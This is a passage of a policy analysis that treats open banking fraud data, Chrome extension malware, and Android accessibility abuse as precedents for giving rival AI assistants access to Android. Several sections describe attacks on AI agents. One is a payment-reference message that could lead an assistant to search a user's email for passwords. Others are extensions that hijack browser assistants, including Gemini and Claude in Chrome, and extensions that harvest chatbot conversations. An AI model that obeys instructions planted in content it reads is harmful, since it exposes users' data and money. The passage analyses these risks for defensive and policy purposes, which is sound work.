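These estimates also leave out the safeguards that developers add around their models, which made a large difference in Anthropic's browser tests. Finished assistants may fail more independently than the models inside them if companies design these safeguards separately, but less independently if many developers buy the same filter.

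Assistants from separate companies fail most independently when the failure has little to do with how a model reads text. A stolen password at one provider doesn't give access to another's servers, and a faulty update affects only the assistant it was written for. This protection depends on what the companies share. For example, two providers that store their users' data with the same cloud company could both lose it in one break-in.

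## What happened when banks were forced to open accounts to rivals?

Banks in the EU have had to give competitors access to customers' accounts since January 2018, when the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect. Millions of people use that access, criminals have reason to exploit it, and banks record much of the resulting fraud.

Open banking, as this arrangement is usually called, mainly tests the attack-surface argument. Someone who connects a budgeting app to a bank account still has the account at the same bank, so the app adds a way into the account without removing any. The money also stays at that bank, so open banking offers little evidence on whether variety makes failures smaller.

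### Access with borrowed passwords

Outside companies were getting into bank accounts long before any law required banks to help them. Companies such as Plaid in the US logged in with the customer's own password and copied what the bank's website displayed, a method called screen scraping. In Germany, the payment company Sofort used customers' login details and one-time codes to pay online shops from the customers' accounts.

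A company with a customer's bank password could do almost anything the customer could do online. A budgeting app that only needed last month's spending could also see the mortgage, and it could move money if the bank required no further check. The bank could not easily distinguish the app from the customer, or from a thief using the same password. To cut off one app, the customer had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. A company that stored passwords for many people at many banks was an attractive target.

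PSD2 brought third-party providers under supervision instead of banning them. These firms read account data or start payments at a customer's request. National financial regulators license them, and each licence is valid throughout the EU. A firm that starts payments needs at least €50,000 in capital, and both kinds of provider need insurance or a similar guarantee.

Suppose a customer buys a €300 chair online and chooses to pay by bank. The shop's payment provider sends the bank a request with the amount and the payee, along with a digital certificate that shows who the provider is and what it is licensed to do. In the most common design, the customer then moves to the bank's own app, sees the amount and the payee, and approves the payment there, so the provider never handles the password.

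The approval normally requires strong customer authentication, which means at least two of something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something they have (such as their phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee, so it stops working if malware later changes the payee.

PSD2 also limits what a provider can do with its access. A firm that starts payments may not change the amount or the payee, or hold the customer's money. A firm that reads accounts may use the data only for the service the customer requested. A bank can block a provider if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, but must report the block to the regulator. Under the Android decision, by contrast, Google would certify and suspend its own competitors.

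If money leaves the account without the customer's authorisation, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, even if a third-party provider started the payment. Customers can therefore go to their own bank without first working out which company failed. The bank then recovers the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. The customer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss after losing a card or phone, and more in cases of gross negligence.

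These refund rules cover payments the customer did not authorise. A customer tricked by a criminal into approving a payment generally has no right to a refund under PSD2.

### The UK's fraud figures

The most detailed data come from the UK, which kept PSD2's rules after leaving the EU. Its competition authority had also ordered the nine largest banks to adopt a common interface. Open Banking Limited, the company that maintains the interface, collects fraud figures from banks. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) reports that 0.017% of open-banking payments in 2025 were fraudulent, about one in 6,000, compared with 0.043% across the wider payments industry.

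By value, however, open banking had a higher fraud rate than the industry, at 0.035% of the money moved compared with 0.026%. Its average fraudulent payment was also larger, at £785 compared with £266.

Open Banking Limited's job is to promote open banking, so it has an interest in a favourable result. Its figures come from six banking groups, whose customers make just over 60% of open-banking payments. That percentage is a share of the market as the company defines it, which is the nine largest banks plus any others that submit data.

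The choice of benchmark affects the result more than either of these problems. The industry figure combines bank transfers with online card purchases. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, counts about 3.2 million cases of criminals using someone's card details to buy things remotely. Those cases make up 86% of the frauds in the benchmark. Open banking avoids this kind of fraud because it has no card number to steal.

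That is an advantage when people use open banking instead of a card, but it doesn't show whether giving outsiders access to bank accounts made those accounts less safe. Answering that requires comparing open-banking payments with other transfers from the same kind of account.

### Compared with ordinary bank transfers

Most open-banking payments travel over Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers. According to Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026), people and businesses made 4.74 billion single immediate payments over it in 2025, worth £3.45 trillion. UK Finance counts 486,050 payments over the system that criminals tricked victims into making. It also counts 37,646 cases in which criminals got into an account remotely and moved the money themselves. Together these give a fraud rate by number of:

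(486,050 + 37,646) / 4.74 billion ≈ 0.011%

The same calculation by value gives about 0.016%.

| Fraud in 2025 | Open banking | Industry benchmark, including cards | Bank transfers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of payments | 0.017% | 0.043% | 0.011% |
| Share of value | 0.035% | 0.026% | 0.016% |
| Average fraud | £785 | £266 | About £1,080 |

Open banking no longer looks safer when card payments are excluded from the comparison. Its fraud rate is about one and a half times that of bank transfers by number of payments and about twice as high by value.

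Delesalle and Davey suggest that open banking's fraud rate by value is higher because people use it for large payments, such as transfers between accounts and investments. The figures support this only in comparison with cards. Their rates imply an average open-banking payment of roughly £380, which is well above the average online card payment of about £80 but around half the average Faster Payment of £727.

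The last column of the table probably understates fraud on transfers. Pay.UK's totals cover every institution, but some institutions don't report fraud to UK Finance. Revolut, for example, participates directly in the UK's payment systems but is not among UK Finance's listed contributors. UK Finance also counts break-ins by case, and one case can include several payments. But to close the gap completely, the missing fraud would have to increase the total by about half by number and more than double it by value.

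The transfer figures also include open-banking payments, but this makes little difference because there were about 30 million of them in September 2025, less than a tenth of all single immediate payments.

An earlier report, *Financial Crime within Open Banking Journeys* (Delesalle and Davey, 2025), breaks down fraud by type for the first half of 2025. Its published fraud rates for bank transfers are too low for this purpose because it divides transfer fraud by the combined number of transfers and online card payments. The last column below shows transfer fraud divided by the number of transfers alone.

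| First half of 2025 | Open banking | Transfers, as published | Transfers, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim tricked into paying, by number | 0.009% | 0.005% | 0.009% |
| Victim tricked into paying, by value | 0.016% | 0.011% | 0.013% |
| Criminal broke into the account, by number | 0.003% | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| Criminal broke into the account, by value | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

On this basis, the two were close in early 2025. The third row is the least reliable because it uses a half-year count of 41,746 break-ins, which is higher than the count UK Finance later published for the whole year. Most of the gap in the full-year figures seems to have arisen after June.

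### Why did the rate rise?

The share of open-banking payments that were fraudulent fell from 0.023% in the second quarter of 2024 to 0.012% in the first quarter of 2025. It then rose for a year, reaching 0.024% in the first quarter of 2026. There were more than 40 million payments a month by then, so that rate would mean nearly 10,000 fraudulent payments a month.

Delesalle and Davey give the fraud rate by value for that quarter as "0.40%", which must be a misprint for 0.040%, because they put its two components at 0.034% for victims tricked into paying and 0.006% for unauthorised payments. The average fraud fell to £676, so criminals were taking smaller amounts more often.

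Most of the banks consulted linked the growth in fraud to the growth in open banking. That can explain a larger number of frauds, but not a higher rate, since the rate already accounts for the number of payments. The rate may be higher because the new payments are riskier than the old ones. Some banks mentioned shops that were new to open banking, and some smaller firms had seen more fraud because payments to particular merchants had grown rapidly.

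In their 2025 report, Delesalle and Davey expected the increase to be part of a wider rise in fraud. UK Finance's later figures partly support this. The share of Faster Payments that criminals tricked people into making rose by about a fifth between the first and second halves of 2025. But open banking's overall fraud rate rose by more than 50%, from 0.013% in the first half to 0.021% in the last quarter.

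None of this proves that the mandate increased total fraud, because a scammer who has persuaded someone to send money can often use an ordinary transfer if open banking is unavailable. Banks also told Delesalle and Davey that open banking accounted for a small share of attacks and that the methods were mostly familiar.

As open banking grew, the amount stolen by criminals who got into accounts remotely fell from £199.5 million in 2021 to £104.4 million in 2025, the lowest total since 2014. This makes it unlikely that third-party providers caused a large increase in theft. But banks also improved their defences over the same period, so the totals can't show what would have happened without the providers.

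### Tricking the customer instead of the bank

Over two thirds of reported open-banking fraud in early 2026 involved criminals tricking victims into paying. Some banks described a newer version of the trick that uses a third-party provider. The victim gets a text message that appears to come from their bank or a well-known shop, warning of a suspicious purchase and offering a refund. A link leads to a fake website, which asks them to connect their bank account to receive the money. The victim then approves a payment out of the account, which the criminals have set up through the provider, believing it is the refund.

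Strong authentication can confirm that the right person approved the payment, but not that they understood it. The trick also depends on people being unfamiliar with the process. People who have used cards for decades know roughly what a card payment looks like, but many have connected a bank account to an outside service only a few times. An AI assistant's request for access to the screen or to other apps will be at least as unfamiliar.

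Some providers also had fraud rates well above average, but Delesalle and Davey found no pattern related to a provider's size or known type of product. That is weak evidence against assuming that small developers will be more dangerous, although the data cover only some of the cases. Sometimes fraud through one provider rose at one bank for a while and then seemed to move to another. Banks that aimed their detection at problem providers were beginning to see less fraud of both kinds.

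Banks can do this only because they know which provider started each payment. Open Banking Limited has also developed extra data that providers can attach, such as the purpose of the payment and whether the provider has a contract with the merchant. A live pilot found that these details would help banks identify fraud and avoid blocking genuine payments, but in most cases providers don't have to supply them.

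A variable recurring payment lets a provider make a series of payments without a new approval each time, within limits that the customer has set. This narrow standing permission did not lead to more fraud. In early 2026, 0.007% of these payments were fraudulent, compared with 0.026% of single payments. The limits may explain only part of the difference, because people have mostly used variable recurring payments to move money between their own accounts, where a scammer has less to gain.

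### What do the EU's figures add?

According to much broader data in the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, criminals took €2.5 billion through credit transfers in 2024, 24% more than the year before. That was about 0.001% of the money transferred. The UK's 0.016% isn't directly comparable, because it covers only Faster Payments, while the EU's total includes other kinds of transfer, some of them very large.

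The EU report doesn't show whether third-party access increased fraud. It analyses payments by method, type of fraud, authentication, liability and geography, but has no chapter on payments that third-party providers start. Payment firms have to identify these payments when they report to their supervisors, so the EU could publish a comparison with other payments.

Card fraud rates in the report were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required, than for domestic payments. The difference probably has other causes too, since fraudsters may prefer to operate across borders. Credit transfers with strong authentication had higher fraud rates than those without it. The EBA and ECB think this is because banks apply it to larger or riskier payments.

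Criminals manipulating the payer accounted for more than half of credit transfer fraud by value. Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* also notes that in newer types of fraud, criminals often persuade legitimate users to authenticate the payment themselves. The EU therefore has the same problem as the UK, and the problem isn't specific to open banking.

The EU and the UK differ in who bears the losses from payment fraud. Customers bore about 85% of losses from credit-transfer fraud in the EU in 2024. In the UK, UK Finance found that victims of authorised fraud got back £354 million of the £576 million they lost in 2025, or 61%. Since October 2024, UK rules have required payment firms to reimburse most individuals whom criminals trick into sending up to £85,000 by Faster Payments. The rules protect victims but don't seem to have reduced open-banking payment fraud, which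 rose after they took effect. Banks told Delesalle and Davey in 2025 that the rules had not driven fraud trends up to then.

### Stolen data leaves less of a record

If a thief copies a year of someone's bank transactions from a budgeting app but never makes a payment from the account, the theft would not appear in the fraud figures. The data could still reveal the person's salary, medical appointments or a donation to a political party.

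There seems to be no public count of data breaches at third-party providers to compare with the payment figures. In one case, in 2020, hackers obtained personal details of about 7.5 million users of Dave, an American cash-advance app that connects to customers' bank accounts. They got in through Waydev, a former software supplier that customers who trusted Dave had probably never heard of. Dave said that the stolen data did not include bank account numbers or financial transactions.

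UK Finance says criminals may use stolen data for months or even years after a breach, and that impersonators often use it to research their victims first. A scammer who knows where a victim shops can write a more convincing message about a refund. If that information came from a budgeting app but the victim paid by ordinary transfer, the statistics would record the loss as transfer fraud. Open banking's fraud rate may therefore leave out some of the harm that open banking causes.

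The protection that licensing provides also depends on how closely regulators examine applicants, and a 2023 EBA peer review found that this varied between countries under PSD2. Some regulators took four to six months to decide, while others took 20 months or more. Since a licence from one country is valid throughout the EU, a firm can apply where it expects the least scrutiny. Google can approve several certifiers for assistants, which could create the same incentive if the certifiers apply its terms differently.

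UK regulators have not solved every problem either. *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (Murray and Buckenham, 2025) summarises research by consultants for the Financial Conduct Authority. The consultants found uneven public trust and unresolved questions about data protection and how customers settle disputes, even though the UK had about 13.3 million active open-banking users by March 2025. Many banks had no direct financial reason to make open banking work well and saw it as a legal burden. Google may see building good interfaces for Gemini's competitors in a similar way.

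### Americans shared their accounts without a mandate

In the US, access spread without such a law. Data aggregators such as Plaid connect thousands of financial apps to banks, and for years they relied largely on screen scraping. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, has estimated that at least 100 million Americans have authorised an outside company to access their accounts.

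Customers who sued Plaid said its login screens, which used banks' names and logos, led them to believe they were dealing with their bank. They also said Plaid collected more data than it needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing and settled for $58 million in 2022. The complaint resembles Apple's warning about an assistant that copies a bank's design, but Plaid was a well-known business and no law had forced banks to give it access.

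Large banks and aggregators have since agreed to replace much of the scraping with dedicated interfaces that give an app a digital token instead of a password. The bank can then identify each app and cancel its access separately, but it also gains power over the terms of access. In September 2025, JPMorgan Chase and Plaid announced an agreement under which Plaid pays JPMorgan for data.

Aggregators are also shared components, as Log4j was. A serious flaw in Plaid could affect the users of many competing apps at once.

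Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, gave Americans a right to their financial data but little detail on how it should work. The CFPB issued the detailed rule only in October 2024. It required banks to provide the data free through a developer interface when the customer, or a company the customer had authorised, requested it. Companies receiving the data could collect, use and keep only what they reasonably needed for the service the customer had asked for.

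Banks challenged the rule in court, and the CFPB, under new leadership, decided to rewrite it. In August 2025, the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* asked who could act as a consumer's "representative" and how banks could recover their costs. According to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*, the CFPB also invited comments on data security and liability for breaches. An AI assistant that collects someone's bank records would need to count as that person's representative.

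The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group for US banks, welcomed the notice and said the 2024 rule had created "real risks of fraud, breaches, and consumer harm". This is the attack-surface argument, and the banks the group represents would gain if competitors had less access or had to pay for it.

In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 rule until the agency finished reconsidering it. CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026) reported in January that the CFPB had dropped a plan for quick interim changes and would go through full rulemaking, with public comment. By August it had sent a proposal to the White House for review without publishing the text, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could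 Put Data-Access Fees at Center* cites lawyers who expect the new version to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests.

Fees could affect security as well as competition. If the official interface becomes expensive, some companies will be tempted to go back to asking customers for their passwords, unless banks can block them.

The EU is also revising its rules, but to give more protection to people who are tricked. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional deal on a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive, PSD3, to succeed PSD2. Payment firms will have to refund customers who are tricked by a criminal impersonating the firm, if the customers report the fraud. Online platforms that ignore warnings about fraudulent content may have to compensate the firms that refunded the victims. Banks will also have to give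 customers a dashboard for seeing and withdrawing the access they have granted. PSD2 remains in force until a transition period ends.

### Which of these protections would work for assistants?

Identification is the easiest protection to copy from open banking. If Android records which assistant took each action, Google and outside investigators could find assistants with unusually high rates of harm, as banks are beginning to do with payment providers. A one-time check before certification would not be enough, because fraud can move between providers and providers can change their practices.

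Narrow interfaces also work for AI agents, but only for some of the features Google must open. A request to schedule a meeting can work much like a payment request. The calendar app receives a date, a time and a guest list, can reject anything else, and can show the user exactly what will happen. Screen automation is closer to screen scraping. The assistant doesn't need the user's password, and Android can still identify the assistant, but the assistant reads pages designed for people and can press any button it finds there. The Android decision therefore requires Google to provide both the kind of access PSD2 introduced and something like the kind PSD2 was meant to replace.

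Strong authentication is harder to transfer to AI assistants because it works best when actions are few and clearly defined, such as a payment with one amount and one payee for the customer to check. An assistant that compares emails, opens apps and changes appointments may take dozens of steps, and a user who had to approve each one might save little effort. Google could still require approval for a few serious actions, such as sending money or deleting an account, if Android can reliably recognise them when the assistant is operating an app's screen.

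PSD2's liability rules depend on money being refundable. A bank can restore a stolen €300 and argue with the provider afterwards. If an assistant sends someone's private messages to a stranger, their privacy can't be restored in the same way, although a court can award compensation. It may also be hard to establish who was at fault when the phone maker, the assistant's developer and the company that trained the model all contributed.

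Open banking gives the least guidance on attacks that deceive an assistant through the content it reads. Anyone who has a person's account details can send them a penny with a short message in the payment reference. An ordinary budgeting app displays the message or uses it to sort the transaction. An assistant might treat the same message as an instruction and, if it also has access to the user's email, search it for passwords. This could happen even with a valid licence, a genuine certificate and the user's properly authenticated consent.

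## What happened when browsers let outside developers extend them?

Open banking gave licensed firms narrow access to accounts, whereas browser makers let nearly anyone publish extensions, small programs that add features such as ad blocking or grammar checks. Many extensions can read and change every page a user visits. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, counted almost 125,000 extensions in Google's store for its Chrome browser, with more than 1.6 billion active users between them.

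No law forced browser makers to allow extensions, and their stores vet developers much more lightly than financial regulators vet payment firms. Extensions are therefore evidence about the effects of broad permissions, not about mandates. The comparison is still useful because an assistant that can read whatever is on a phone's screen has similarly broad access.

### What an extension can see and do

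Every extension has a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs and the websites it works on. A developer can name a few sites or ask for all of them. If the developer asks for all of them, Chrome warns the user that the extension can "read and change all your data on all websites". If the user agrees, the extension can insert its own code, called a content script, into the pages they open. That code can read an email or a bank balance and change what the user sees.

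Other permissions cover the traffic between the browser and websites. According to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), an extension with the right permission can read a password from a login form before the browser sends it. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that ad blockers and password managers rely on the same abilities as malicious extensions. Users can therefore learn little about a developer's intentions from a list of permissions. Hsu and colleagues found that harmful and harmless extensions mostly used the same browser functions, but those containing malware typically requested four such permissions, while harmless ones requested only one.

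### Review and automatic updates

Google reviews extensions before they appear in the Chrome Web Store, and it looks more closely at those that request access to all websites. Malicious developers may have learned to avoid that closer review by listing sites individually. In the data that Hsu and colleagues collected, a quarter of the extensions containing malware listed 198 or more addresses, and the most common were Gmail and national versions of Google's site.

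*A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) tested the review process by submitting harmful samples to the Chrome and Firefox stores. Automated scans caught samples that requested excessive permissions or disguised their code, but missed samples that imitated a legitimate tool and waited before doing anything harmful.

Chrome then updates extensions automatically. This delivers security fixes quickly, but it also means people run code that didn't exist when they consented. Chrome prompts them again only if the new version needs further permissions that carry a warning, so an extension that can already read every site can start copying private messages without another prompt.

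Updates also give reviewers much more to check. For *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador collected 366,617 extensions over four years and found 902,532 versions of them. A certified phone assistant could change even more easily, because its provider can replace the model on its servers without updating the app.

### How many harmful extensions did the store contain?

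Hsu and colleagues used records from ChromeStats, a service that has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020. They identified the extensions that Google had removed by May 2023 for containing malware or breaking the store's rules, and added 184 in which other researchers had found exploitable flaws. This gave them 26,014 extensions with a known problem and 226,762 without one.

| Problem | Extensions | Users in total | Average users per extension |
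|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10,426 | 280 million | 27,000 |
| Broke the store's rules | 15,404 | 63 million | 4,000 |
| Exploitable flaw | 184 | 3 million | 16,000 |

The total of 346 million users counts people once for each of these extensions they had, so the number of individuals was lower. It includes them whether or not they lost anything.

On average, an extension with malware stayed in the store for 380 days after its last update. Hsu and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since the extension might have been harmful before that update. But the figure could also be too high, because older extensions could load new code from a server and turn harmful without an update. Users' ratings gave little warning. Among rated extensions with malware, the median score was almost five out of five.

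Google responded that less than 1% of extensions contain malware, according to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*. The share is about 4% in the figures from Hsu and colleagues. Both numbers can be right because Google was describing the store at one time, while the researchers added up nearly three years of removals. But their count relies on Google's decisions, so it leaves out any malware that Google never found.

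"Malware" also covers a wide range of harm. In the largest groups of similar rule-breaking extensions, Moreno and colleagues found that 83% of the extensions replaced the new-tab page, often just to show a different wallpaper. Developers can use such pages to display advertisements or spread worse software, but many of the 280 million users probably experienced a nuisance rather than a theft.

The same study found a basic weakness in Google's review. Of the rule-breaking extensions it identified, 86% were identical or nearly identical to ones that Google had already removed. In one example from Hsu and colleagues, nine screenshot tools had the same background code. Google removed one in January 2023, another in February and a third in March, although none of the three had changed in the meantime. Comparing new submissions with past removals would be a fairly easy improvement, and certifiers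 of phone assistants could do it from the start.

No count of the whole store seems to extend beyond March 2024. Newer reports cover particular campaigns, so they can't show whether extensions in general have become safer. The campaigns are still large. In October 2026, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a group of extensions with 13.4 million installs that sent people's searches through the operators' servers to earn money.

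Two months earlier, the security company Socket had found 19 Chrome and Edge extensions that stole login details and cryptocurrency, as Zanki (2026) describes in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*. They reached 80,000 users, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). The search campaign had more than 160 times as many installs, but having a wallet stolen harms a user much more than having a search redirected.

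### Malicious developers, new owners and stolen accounts

Some developers intend harm from the start. In December 2025, researchers found two extensions that posed as AI assistants and copied people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), more than 900,000 people had downloaded them. The more popular one had a "Featured" badge, which Google awards only after its store team reviews an extension.

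Developers of malicious extensions often publish more of them. Hsu and colleagues found 30 developers who had each published more than 100 extensions containing malware. Google's policy is to suspend repeat offenders, but Moreno and colleagues found that 11% of the apparently rule-breaking extensions still in the store came from publishers that had already had extensions removed.

An honest developer can also sell an extension. The buyer acquires the permissions that users gave the previous owner and can send an update to every user. Dark Mode Google Docs had 500,000 users and started showing advertising after it changed owners, according to Risky Plugins' *Dark Mode Google Docs Added Advertising After an Ownership Change*. Risky Plugins says that calling it spyware would go beyond the evidence. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that two smaller extensions, QuickLens with about 7,000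 users and ShotBird with about 800, became malicious after they were sold.

Open banking has stricter rules on changes of ownership. Under PSD2, anyone who wants to buy a large stake in a firm that initiates payments must notify its regulator in advance. Chrome's users get no comparable chance to reconsider when an extension gets a new owner.

Third, an attacker can take over an honest developer's account. On 24 December 2024, this happened to Cyberhaven, a company whose software stops employees from leaking business data. An employee received a phishing email and authorised a malicious outside application, according to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025). The attacker could then publish a new version of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension under the company's name.

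The malicious version was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December until 2:50 a.m. the next day, just over 25 hours, according to a public statement by Cyberhaven's chief executive, *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024). The security team noticed it after about 22 hours and removed it from the store within another hour. Browsers that had updated in the meantime could have sent the attacker cookies and login sessions, which can give access to an account without its password. The attacker seemed to want accounts on AI platforms and social media advertising services. Cyberhaven delivered a clean version through the same update system.

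Early reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024), covered only part of the campaign. By 2 January, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) reported at least 36 compromised extensions with about 2.6 million users. That total includes everyone who used the extensions, whether or not the attackers stole their data.

Certification would not have prevented this kind of attack, since a company can pass a strict assessment and lose control of its account months later. The 36 extensions did different jobs, but attackers could phish their developers in the same way because all of the developers published through Google's store. Rival Android assistants could share a similar weakness if their developers publish through Google's app store.

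### Extensions that collect conversations with chatbots

The largest known collection of AI conversations came from Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension that promised privacy by hiding its users' location and traffic. Koi, a security company that sells tools for detecting risky extensions, found that it recorded what people typed into ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the responses they received.

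When the user opened one of these services, the extension inserted a script written for that site. The script replaced the browser functions that send and receive data, so each prompt and answer passed through the extension's code. The extension then sent copies to Urban VPN's servers. It did this even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

The data collection began with an automatic update on 9 July 2025. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the publisher, including an ad blocker. Together, the eight had more than 8 million users on Chrome and Edge, and all but one carried a "Featured" badge.

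The publisher had disclosed some of this. A consent prompt mentioned "ChatAI communication" but presented the monitoring as protection. In its privacy policy, the company said it shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker, and disclosed AI prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". People who had installed the extension before the July update never saw the new prompt. The company is hard to classify as simply malicious or honest, because it had a legal name, a working product and a policy that described what it did.

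Using several chatbots gave these people no protection, because the extension collected data from all of them. Under the Android decision, an uncertified app with screen access could similarly record a user's conversations with Gemini and every rival assistant, however secure each of them was.

Other extensions have needed less access. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a "ChatGPT Ad Blocker" that copied ChatGPT pages and sent them to a private Discord channel. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) demonstrates an attack that needs only clipboard access, a script on ChatGPT's page and a connection to the attacker's server. The security company LayerX showed that even extensions with no special permissions could get into popular chatbots' pages, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*.

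### Taking over the browser's own assistant

Browser makers have recently added assistants that can do much more than an ordinary extension, so an extension that hijacks one gains powers the user never gave it.

Unit 42 found a flaw in Chrome's built-in Gemini panel. The panel displays a page from Gemini's website, and Chrome gives that page special powers, such as reading files on the computer. Extensions can normally modify Gemini's website in an ordinary tab, where the page has no such powers, but Chrome also let them modify the page in the panel. Once the user opened the panel, a malicious extension could turn on the camera and microphone, take screenshots and read local files. Unit 42 told Google on 23 October 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026.

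The method also worked on Google's competitors. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that Forever Security, another research company, used the same idea against assistants from Perplexity, Microsoft, Opera and Anthropic. All five products, including Google's, had a powerful component in the browser that accepted commands from a single trusted web page, so an extension that could change that page could send it commands.

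| What a hijacker could do | Gemini in Chrome | Perplexity Comet | Microsoft Edge | Opera Neon | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct the AI agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read files on the computer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Take screenshots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use the camera and microphone | Yes | No | No | No | No |

These were demonstrations, and they required the victim to have already installed the attacker's extension. As with the Model Context Protocol, competing products shared a design mistake, but the damage it allowed varied between them.

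Claude in Chrome had another flaw that was easier to exploit. LayerX found that any extension, even one with no permissions, could give Claude instructions and make it act for an attacker. Anthropic said it already knew of the problem and would fix it in the next version. LayerX says the fix was partial and that its researchers could still exploit the flaw. An extension with few powers could therefore use those of a stronger program, as the weak phone assistant does when it plants instructions in a shared calendar.

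### Did tighter rules help?

Google has since restricted extensions through Manifest V3, a set of rules it announced in 2019 and enforced in stages. The earlier rules let an extension download code from its developer's server after Google had reviewed the extension. Manifest V3 requires developers to include all their code in the package they submit, so reviewers can at least see what will run.

The other main change affects how extensions block content. An ad blocker used to inspect each request before the browser sent it and decide whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, it gives the browser a list of rules, and the browser does the blocking. An ad blocker can therefore work without seeing all of its user's traffic. But extensions can still get permission to watch requests, and content scripts can still read pages.

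There is little evidence that the new rules have made users safer. No study seems to have compared the harm from extensions before and after the change. Urban VPN delivered its data-collecting scripts in an ordinary update, which the ban on outside code does not prevent. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) also demonstrates a way to include outside resources under the new rules and warns that the new blocking system has introduced bugs. Unit 42 and Forever Security both used that blocking system in their attacks on Gemini. The flaw was in how Chrome protected the Gemini panel, but the attacks reached it through an interface that Google had introduced partly for security.

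Manifest V3 may also have weakened ad blockers, which protect people from trackers and malicious advertisements. It limits the number and complexity of their blocking rules. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so critics doubt that security was its only motive. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that analysts dispute both the security and the performance arguments for the change.

The measured loss has been small so far. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared the old and new versions of four widely used ad blockers and found no statistically significant decline in how well they blocked ads or trackers. That result doesn't cover every tool, and advertisers may learn to evade fixed rules in ways a more flexible blocker could have handled.

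Google will have a similar conflict of interest when it certifies Gemini's competitors, and its decisions may be harder for users to avoid. Chrome users who dislike Manifest V3 can switch to Firefox, whose version of the rules preserves ad blockers' abilities. If Google refused to certify someone's preferred assistant, that person might have to buy a different phone.

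## What happened when Android apps could read and operate other apps?

A browser extension can mostly act only within the browser, but an Android app with permission to use the accessibility service can read and operate nearly every other app on the phone. Google created the service for people who can't see or touch a screen in the usual way. Many banking trojans, malicious programs that steal from people's accounts, now rely on it, and some AI assistants have used it too. The service is the older form of access closest to what the Android decision requires.

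### How one app operates another

A developer builds the service into an ordinary app, and the user turns it on in the phone's settings. It then runs in the background, and Android notifies it of events such as a new window, a tap or a change in a text box. The service can request a structured list of the elements on the screen, such as a heading, an amount and a button labelled "Pay". It can then have Android press the button, fill in a box or swipe. The sandbox still keeps the app out of other apps' files, but much of what those files contain eventually appears on the screen.

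Very different programs use these abilities:

| Program | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader for a blind user | The labels of buttons and text | Speaks them aloud and presses the button the user chooses |
| Password manager | The login boxes in an app | Fills in the username and password |
| AI assistant | The products in a shopping app | Adds the requested items to the basket |
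| Banking trojan | Login details and the account balance | Sends money to a criminal |

heise online's *Android 17* gives Bitwarden as an example of a password manager that works this way. All four programs make similar requests to Android, so the permission reveals little about what a developer intends, as with browser extensions.

In 2017, Fratantonio and colleagues showed in *Cloak and Dagger* that an app could obtain the permission without the user realising. Their app used a second permission, to draw over other apps, which Android at the time granted automatically to apps from Google's store. The app displayed a harmless-looking tutorial on top of the settings page, and the user's taps landed on the switches underneath. The app could then record typing and install more software. None of the 20 people in their user study noticed the attack.

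### How a trojan uses the permission

Criminals now often persuade the user to turn on the accessibility service. In Taiwan in 2026, they used an app for watching short dramas, which people downloaded from websites and links outside the official stores. *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026) summarises what the police found when they examined some victims' phones. The app showed a fake Google Play update and asked to set up a VPN connection, which the police say was meant to block the phone's security checks. It then installed a second app with no icon, and tutorial screens repeatedly prompted the user to grant the accessibility permission.

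Once the trojan had that permission, it granted itself others, including access to text messages and the power to lock or wipe the phone. The criminals could then watch and operate the phone remotely, record the bank password as the owner typed it, and read one-time codes. Some victims reported transfers between late night and early morning.

When a criminal operates a customer's own phone and banking app, the transfer comes from a device the bank already trusts. This gets around checks that would stop a thief using another device. For example, a bank that asks for a password and a code sent to the customer's phone assumes a criminal is unlikely to have both.

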